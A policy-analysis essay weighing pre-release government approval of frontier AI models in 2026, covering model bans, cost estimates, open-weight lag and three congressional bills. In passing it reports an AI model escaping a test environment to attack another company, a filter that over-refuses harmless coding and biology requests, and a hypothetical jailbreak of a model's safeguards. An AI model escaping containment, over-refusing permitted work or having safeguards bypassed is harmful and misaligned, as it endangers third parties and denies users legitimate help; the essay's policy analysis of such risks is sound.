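Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, the research group combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing gave partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more because they searched more. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false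 alarms than older models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which is useful when human attention is scarce.

Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mostly need to find and repair them. Epoch AI's results therefore support keeping Mythos away from attackers more strongly than they support the claim that defenders needed it.

Security specialists disagreed about the danger. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on real attacks (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like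 models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests that rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as highly as Mythos, which would make the restriction look pointless. Epoch AI responds that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

### Who was left out?

Nine of the eleven outside organisations that Anthropic (2026) named at the launch were technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The other two were a bank and the Linux Foundation. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare and communications. In June the company began adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those sectors.

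It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number, but they protect a much larger share of the public, because a fix from Microsoft reaches everyone who installs it. A hospital benefits if its suppliers are partners, but not if it relies on software from a small local firm that wasn't invited.

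### What users lost in June and July

Fable was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. Customers had had access to it for only three days before that, and Anthropic kept its older models running. They therefore lost the difference between Fable and the next best model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who worked 10% faster with Fable would have lost a little over one day's work across the ban's twelve working days.

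*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, an article by the marketing company MarketScale, describes much greater disruption. It says that businesses in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost tools "embedded in production workflows". But it doesn't name any of these businesses or estimate their losses, and few hospitals would have built their operations around a three-day-old model. The article's broader warning is more persuasive: buying Claude through a different cloud company didn't protect customers, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Businesses may now pay to keep a second supplier ready, and that cost will continue even if the government never repeats the ban.

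Anthropic's losses are also unclear. In its share prospectus, Anthropic listed the June ban as a risk and warned of harm to its reputation, according to a Reuters report published by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning about "material revenue losses" referred to its February dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. All but the last day of the ban fell in the second quarter, so the ban can explain the slowdown only if customers who left in June stayed away. Any customers who moved to OpenAI should not count in full as a loss to society, because OpenAI gained their business.

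For customers, the ban's most lasting effect may be the new filter that Anthropic added to get Fable back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. When the filter blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which customers could also use during the ban. If the filter wrongly diverted 5% of a customer's work, that customer would lose the equivalent of about 18 days of Fable in a year, almost as much as they lost in the ban. Anthropic says the new filter catches more harmless requests than the old one, but hasn't said how many more.

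Companies can also impose such costs. Two days before the ban, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had backed away from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 12 days, and existing users kept what they already had. The easiest loss to estimate is the delayed savings from Terra, which OpenAI described as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business spending $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 would have paid about $2,000 more over those 12 days than it would have paid for Terra.

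| Restriction | What is documented | What people assert or nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, 19 days | All customers lost access; older models stayed available | Disrupted businesses, lost sales, customers who left for good |
| Mythos 5, 14 days or more | Selected US organisations got it back on 26 June; foreign partners waited longer | Flaws that went unrepaired |
| GPT-5.6, 12 days | Most customers had to wait | Lost output, and higher bills for those who would have chosen Terra |
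| Fable's new filter | It blocks more harmless coding requests | How much useful work it diverts |

Losing Mythos 5 probably did little harm to defenders. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access on 26 June. Anthropic's assurance about its older models implies that partners could use Mythos Preview in the meantime, and Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only modestly better.

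The benefits of the two restrictions are as poorly documented as the costs, because officials have published no evidence of what either one prevented.

### Would approval slow innovation without improving safety?

Castro argues against requiring approval before release in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro contrasts aircraft certification, which takes five to nine years, with AI models, which developers replace every few months. Foreign labs would also keep releasing models, so a determined attacker could get similar abilities elsewhere. Castro thinks the underlying problem is insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI.

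The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay, since the reviews of 2026 took days or weeks. The argument about insecure software is good, but it supports a staged release at least as well as an immediate one, because software companies can repair old flaws more safely if they get a powerful tool before criminals do. The argument about foreign models depends on how far behind those models are. A restriction that gives defenders three months is useful even if every attacker has an equivalent model in the fourth month.

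*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delay itself kills people. It cites the delays in approving beta-blockers, and contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays useful. But the drug figure covers the whole process from discovery onwards, and the FDA's standard review is supposed to take ten months of that. A 30-day review would take 7% to 10% of an AI model's useful life.

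Delaying a release can still be expensive. Suppose a new model is worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces. A 30-day delay then costs them about $1 billion. That is worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance of an attack causing $50 billion in damage by more than two percentage points. The delay is wasteful if officials spend the month confirming what the developer already told them. Nobody has shown how much a government review reduces the chance of such an attack.

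Both critics support some oversight but object to letting officials refuse a release. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to test frontier models, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports voluntary tests and early access for defenders. Project Glasswing would still have happened under their approach, because Anthropic wanted to restrict Mythos. But their approach would not stop a less cautious developer with the same test results from launching its model.

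### Compliance costs and head starts

Critics often say that approval favours large companies, since an application costs a small company as much as a large one. The logic is sound, but the two critics put no figure on that cost for AI. Anthropic's experience gives only a rough idea. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards before launching Fable, and it promised staff and computing power to the government to end the ban, but it has not priced either measure.

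NuScale's application for its first reactor design cost more than $500 million, a deliberately high comparison for the cost of approving a frontier model. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so a $500 million bill would take 0.4% of its money. The same bill would bankrupt a start-up that had raised $50 million. But such a start-up could not afford to train a frontier model, so a rule limited to frontier models would rarely apply to it.

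Delay may hurt a new entrant more than paperwork does. Anthropic could sell its older models while Fable was off the market, but a company with only one product would have nothing else to sell. If it had $120 million in the bank and monthly costs of $20 million, it would use up a sixth of its money during a 30-day review, and it might not survive a review with no fixed end. A firm deadline would help such a company more than a lower fee would.

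Early-access partners get an advantage too. Palo Alto Networks, one of the first Glasswing partners, sells security products. Epoch AI cites the company's claim that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. Competitors without Mythos missed part of that benefit, though the claim also covers OpenAI's models. No public figures show that the excluded companies lost customers because of this. The advantage is easier to justify when a partner's repairs protect other people than when the partner mainly uses the model to improve what it sells.

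Open-weight developers can earn money from a hosted version while they wait to publish the weights, as the Chinese lab Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes the hosted launch on 23 October, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, with the weights to follow by 4 November. A 30-day review of the weights, starting at the hosted launch, would have made people who wanted their own copy wait another 18 days, which seems a modest delay. A refusal would have been far worse for them, because they would have had to rely on a hosted service that someone else could switch off.

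American open-weight developers have more reason than Moonshot to worry about an American rule, since Moonshot could ignore it. But a rule limited to frontier models might not cover theirs, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched a score that the leading closed models had reached about six months earlier.

### How much of a lead does a review use up?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, takes each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

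If a review had delayed Fable 5.1 by 30 days and Moonshot had kept to its own timetable, the American lead when Kimi's weights were released would have fallen from 64 days to 34. Other estimates of the lag suggest that the delay would have mattered less.

| Estimate of the open-weight lag | Length | Share used by a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi's weights came out | 64 days | 47% |
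| Raschka, on 3 December | 93 days | 32% |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | About 4 months | About 25% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | 10% to 12% |

In the last of these estimates, the gap was only four to six months on tests with public questions. This may be because developers of open models prepare for the public tests, in which case the longer figure would be closer to the truth. But Willison reports an index on which Kimi had already passed Fable 5.1 and trailed only Opus 5.5. All these figures describe general ability, and a foreign model's lag in hacking could be longer or shorter.

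If the developer keeps working on the next model during each 30-day review, every release comes 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. If each review also holds up that work by 30 days, the delays add up, so the third release is 90 days late and nearly all of the three-month lead is gone.

| Model | Release without a review | Release if development continues | Release if each review also stops development |
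|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 January | 31 January | 31 January |
| Second | 1 April | 1 May | 31 May |
| Third | 1 July | 31 July | 29 September |

The middle case is more likely for a large lab. During a review, the developer can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and it can train the next model on some of the computers that would have served customers. Development would slow if the lab needed the revenue, had to lend its best engineers to the government's testers, or could improve the next model only by watching how customers used this one. If reviews set back each new model by six days, for instance, the third release would be 42 days late.

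A public release date is also a poor measure of national strength. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Labs keep those models during a review, and American security agencies may get access before anyone else. A review could also slow foreign competitors that rely on distillation, because they can't train on a model's answers until they can use the model.

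The commercial cost is harder to avoid. A company in Seoul that needs a model this month may choose Kimi and stay with it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere grow faster. The warning is not a measurement, but the June ban gave foreign customers a reason to doubt American suppliers. They would probably mind a review before launch much less, because it does not interrupt a service they already use.

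### Do Americans want slower AI?

Public concern about AI is widespread, so a politician who says voters want the fastest possible progress is probably wrong.

Voters who want slower AI progress don't necessarily want an approval rule. A 30-day review can delay every release without slowing development, so it might give them very little of what they want. They might prefer limits on training, stricter liability or fewer data centres. They might also distrust the officials who would make the decisions, especially if another party controlled the White House.

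A person's opinion about the pace of AI development also doesn't show what they would give up to slow it. They might be willing to wait a month for a new chatbot but object to losing one they use at work, or might support a delay for hacking tools but oppose one for a model that helps doctors. To measure support for an approval rule, a pollster would have to describe who decides, how long they may take and what happens to people who are waiting. The pollster would then have to ask some respondents about a rule with a 30-day limit and others about one with no limit. A large difference between the two groups would show legislators that voters care as much about the deadline as about the principle of requiring approval.

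## Which approval rules are before Congress, and whom does each favour?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed rules that a pollster could ask voters about. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act for comment before formally introducing it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July.

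All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every release it covers. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

### The retreat from overriding state laws

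In June, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, says that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept such an override, and that Trahan attributed her support to news of Mythos's hacking abilities.

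The July version of FRONTIER (H.R. 9925) still aimed for one national rule. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Senators were discussing a similar bargain in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the federal government would gain the power to block models, and the states would lose some of their AI laws.

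None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. For FRONTIER, this is the clearest change since July, and because of it the bill has lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte, at least for now. He is not formally on the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

A federal override of state laws would help developers most, because they could follow one set of rules. The differences they complain about are still small, since New York copied much of its law from California, but Illinois has added annual audits and other states may write different rules. For the public, the main danger is timing. If Congress suspended state laws for three years from the day a bill passed, and the federal rules took effect 18 months later, nobody would be enforcing either set during those 18 months.

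### What each bill would require

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, the private auditors also proposed in the June draft, would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, under which companies seek consent even though no law requires it.

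The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before developers released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which a rule about release could not do.

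FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers by size. A large developer is one that has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the plan.

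For a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, a licensed verification organisation must also assess whether the developer's plan and safeguards are good enough. California's law has no such requirement.

In the table, "July" marks terms from the July version of FRONTIER, and a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills does not cover.

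| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models | Frontier models | July: models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Standard | — | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal standard; July: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
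| Who can block release | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | The government; July: Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Time limit for a test | — | — | July: yearly audits |
| Appeal | — | Sponsors promise "due process" | — |
| Secrecy | — | — | July: plans are public, with redactions that the developer must justify |
| Liability and penalties | — | Liability for models' unintended actions; civil penalties | July: up to $10 million and 10 years in prison for violating an emergency order |
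| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force; July: one national standard |
| Start date | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | July: federal rules within 180 days, company plans within a year |

The penalties in the FRONTIER column come from a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The time limits and appeals will matter as much as the main powers, because they determine what happens when a test is late or a developer thinks the regulator is wrong.

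### A familiar formula in the July bill

FRONTIER's July text defines acceptable safety in almost the same way as the simple threshold for Heron. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. With the earlier figures, an auditor would have to be more than 90% confident that Heron was safe.

But the bill counts only catastrophic risk in this calculation. It defines that, much as California's law does, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used Heron in 1,000 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. An auditor would leave out all of that damage while still counting all of Heron's benefits.

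The definition also leaves out a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on training but sold nothing, because a large developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. Such a company would not have to publish a plan or hire an auditor, even if it gave its model weights away. The bill lets the regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending as technology changes, but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and the regulator would need a new law to cover them.

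The July text handles changes to a model better. It counts a significant change in how a developer deploys its model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Heron's developer could not assume that an assessment of the hosted service also covered the weights.

### Heron under the three bills

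Suppose Heron's developer is large enough for all three bills to apply. A week before the launch, outside researchers report a way around Heron's safeguards. The developer says older models can already do everything the technique unlocks. Government experts think it unlocks most of Heron's hacking ability. A test on harder targets could settle the question, but it will take another 45 days and may be inconclusive.

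Under the MONITOR Act, a verification organisation would run the test and the regulator would decide. Heron could not go on sale without approval, so a late test would keep it off the market unless the law made approval automatic after a deadline, as American drug law did before 1962. An inconclusive test would also keep it off the market if the developer had to prove that Heron was safe. If Heron were worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaced, the 45 days would cost them about $1.5 billion.

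Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside the company might have found the technique months earlier. If they hadn't, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether Heron was unacceptably dangerous. If an unfinished test counted as a failure to meet the government's standards, Heron would have to wait. If the developer could launch unless the Secretary objected, the government would have to argue against the launch with incomplete evidence.

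The liability rule would make the developer more cautious about launching in the second case, though perhaps not cautious enough. It covers unintended actions by a model, which fits a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. It fits less well if a criminal directs Heron to attack a hospital, because the model is then doing what its user intended.

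Under FRONTIER's July terms, the developer would make the first decision on launch, following its own plan. A verification organisation could criticise the plan and recommend changes, but an inconclusive finding would probably not stop the launch. The Commerce Secretary could stop it only after identifying a "present or impending" catastrophic risk.

The two sides could then argue about the definition, which covers help with building a cyberweapon only if the help is "not publicly available". Heron's developer would reply that anyone can get the same help from an open-weight model. The government could point to another clause, which excludes risks from public information only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. This suggests that the drafters did not want developers to justify releasing one dangerous model by pointing to another. But the developer's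 argument also has some merit, since blocking Heron would protect nobody if attackers already had an equal tool. Congress could avoid the dispute by telling the regulator to count only the harm that a release would add.

Which side a rule favours when a model's safety is uncertain can matter more than who tests the model. If Heron is 85% likely to be safe, blocking it is the better choice under the earlier figures. At the same probability, release is better if rivals' models already allow two-thirds of the damage Heron could do.

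Withdrawing unsafe models after release can also change the result. If 85 of the models in 100 disputes like this one are safe and 15 are not, releasing them all produces 85 − 135 = −50. But if officials can recognise an unsafe hosted model and shut it down after a tenth of its useful life, and harm builds up evenly, each unsafe model does 0.9 of harm instead of 9, and the total rises to 85 − 13.5 = 71.5. FRONTIER's emergency power could work well under these conditions. It would be a poor substitute for approval if the developer published the weights, or if the first attack did most of the damage.

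### Who gains from each bill?

While the danger remains in doubt, the hospital patient in Heron's case does best under the MONITOR Act, because the model stays off the market. The programmer who wants Heron loses, as does a new company with nothing else to sell. The Act would also give officials the most control over when a company starts earning money. Without deadlines, published reasons and an appeal, they could use that control for other purposes.

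The SAFE AI Act favours people outside the market more broadly. It would give some victims a claim against the developer and cover models that a company uses only internally. It would give the government much more information than either of the other bills, but companies would have to let officials see their most valuable research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Developers that have avoided careful testing would have to do it, while the main burden on those that already test carefully may be having officials on site.

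FRONTIER leaves developers the most freedom and gives small ones the most protection from compliance costs. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, stressed that it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Firms that build on other companies' models would also benefit, because the government would interrupt a service only in an emergency. The public would learn more than it does now, but would still depend on a developer's judgment until a danger became imminent.

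### What Anthropic proposed

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of letting technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. That criticism is weak because, as Neely points out, a threshold for emergency action doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. Anthropic also didn't invent these numbers. California's law and the July version of FRONTIER use nearly the same ones.

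The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Suppose Heron would probably help someone cause a billion-dollar blackout within two years, but nobody knows who or when. A judge might find the risk serious but not imminent. By the time officials could name an attacker and a target, the developer might have published the weights. The draft's effect would also depend on how certain the judge had to be, because a 5% chance of fifty deaths is much easier for the government to show than a 51% chance.

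In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) makes a more serious objection. He argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable with a letter, whereas under the draft officials would have to persuade a judge. Hashim would be right about the added difficulty if the draft replaced officials' existing export powers, but if it left those powers alone, it would give them a second way to block a model.

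A court hearing, however, has the advantage of letting both sides present evidence in a dispute like the one over Fable, and it resembles the procedure the Supreme Court required of film censors. The judge could issue a short temporary order while experts ran a test. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, since it would have made the June action harder, but other developers and their customers would get the same protection.

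### What consumer and safety groups want

On 16 September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wanted evaluators to examine models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was also signed by AI safety organisations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the demands had support across political camps.

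The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands. FRONTIER meets the third and part of the second, but fails the first because it has no binding federal standards. The MONITOR Act would require independent evaluation and leave stronger state laws in place. Whether it would satisfy the first demand depends on who writes the standard for approval.

The letter's signatories called their demands a minimum and did not ask for approval of every release. A government could meet those demands with strict standards and penalties while letting developers decide whether to launch. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a related idea from the Senate talks, a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty of care adapts easily to new dangers,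 but a developer may not know which steps count as reasonable until the government or a court finds its own inadequate.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements for containment, which means keeping a model from escaping its test environment. The bill's July text already required developers' plans to cover internal use and listed loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident. But it let each developer write its own precautions, so two companies could test equally dangerous models with very different safeguards.

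### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. The problem is acute in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A verification organisation that works for two of the five leading labs might lose half its revenue if one of them leaves.

FRONTIER's July text is meant to prevent this. A verification organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods to the regulator. It can lose its licence if the models it has verified prove inadequately protected. A similar rule for the separate yearly audits bars the developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. But the developer may still pay the auditor's fee, so the auditor could still fear losing the developer's business.

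An auditing organisation can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would also give auditors a reason to list every conceivable weakness, in case one later caused a disaster. A regulator who received 200 warnings about Heron might not notice the two that mattered.

A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Economists including Esther Duflo tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, published in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes checked by others. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

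Congress could easily copy the random assignment and central fund, but the checks would be harder. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two competent teams may get different results from the same model because they used different prompts or gave it different tools. The regulator would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests itself, with the same access to the model.

The aviation regulator's experience with Boeing shows that separating the auditor from the developer is not enough if the developer controls what information the auditor sees. Auditors would need to know about abandoned tests and internal versions of a model, not just the results the company selects.

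### Why companies object to audits

Developers who oppose compulsory audits usually argue that the field has no settled standards and too few qualified auditors. They also worry about giving outsiders access to research secrets and model weights. California's legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53 before passing it in 2025.

The shortage of auditors is a problem. The July version of FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verification organisations. If only two qualified, developers might wait months for an assessment, and the regulator might hesitate to revoke either one's licence.

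Secrecy is a stronger argument for careful handling than for exemption. FRONTIER's July text requires a secure way to submit reports and protects trade secrets. Auditors can run many tests on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the weights. The claim that outside audits are impractical is also harder to defend now that six leading companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

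The companies could still reasonably object to duplicate audits. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and federal auditors might ask for much of the same evidence in a different format. Letting one audit count for both governments would reduce the repeated work without weakening the stricter standard.

### Should the government run the tests?

The Institute for Security and Technology raises a different doubt about private auditors. The framework it reviewed in June would build a private auditing industry from scratch for only about five frontier labs. The institute thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent. This view supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the other two bills.

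Under the same framework, CAISI could not block a release, even if it had not finished its mandatory test. The institute says the rest of the framework would be made effective by liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. Liability would give Heron's developer a reason to wait for a late test result, even though it could legally launch. Like a damage charge, liability works only if victims can trace the harm to Heron and the developer can afford to pay.

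CAISI's capacity matters under all these systems. The June draft from Rep. Trahan's office would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. If five labs each released four frontier models a year, the centre would have $5 million per release. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including salary, equipment and computing time, the centre could pay for 200 evaluators, or 40 for each lab, which is about as many people as Europe's AI safety unit has in total.

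These figures suggest that an agency large enough to examine the leading labs is affordable. But Congress might not provide the money. An authorisation only permits later spending, and Gizmodo notes that CAISI has no funding unless Congress approves it. The centre would also have to hire people whom the labs could pay much more.

Even with private auditors, the government would need a capable agency. Under the MONITOR Act, someone in government would have to understand a disputed test well enough to accept or reject it. Charging developers fees could pay for more reviewers, but drug regulation shows that tying fees to deadlines can put pressure on reviewers' decisions.

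Under an approval rule, a staff shortage at the agency delays releases, which gives developers a reason to support more funding for the agency. Under the framework the institute reviewed, developers may instead prefer an agency too small to finish its tests.

### Standards that companies write

FRONTIER's critics want the government to write the safety standards because developers can set themselves easy ones. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers FRONTIER the most promising proposal so far because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Licensed organisations could update their tests as models and methods changed.

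King's argument is strongest against standards written into a statute. Congress might require a particular hacking test in 2027, and developers might have trained their models to handle it by 2028. Congress could instead have an agency write and update the standards, as the SAFE AI Act would. That would give the public a common minimum without requiring a new law for every new test.

The July version of FRONTIER already does part of this. The regulator must issue minimum requirements for developers' plans within 180 days of the law's passage and review them every year. But each developer still identifies its own risk thresholds, as in Europe. A verification organisation could reject a threshold that was too lax, but the developer might then look for a more lenient organisation.

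Government standards can also be bad. An agency might choose a test because it is easy to score, or copy the practices of the largest developer. Smaller labs could then have to use expensive methods that don't suit their models. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing proposed standards and letting outside researchers challenge them.

### Eighteen months without standards

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. A developer that released a new model every three months would release six during those 18 months.

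The government needs time to write standards, hire evaluators and take public comment. If it started testing on the first day, it would have to use whatever methods the companies or CAISI already had. But it doesn't have to delay every task until the slowest is finished. FRONTIER's July text would set separate deadlines, requiring federal rules within 180 days and developers' plans within a year. The SAFE AI Act could similarly require evaluators to enter the companies before the government finishes the standards they will later enforce, so that they can learn which tests produce reliable results.

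The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. Jacobs describes these as powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". They would cover some of the worst cases, but for 18 months the Secretary would have to judge the danger without the evaluators and standards in the rest of the bill. A developer in a dispute like the one over Fable might gain a right to be heard but would still have no agreed test to pass.
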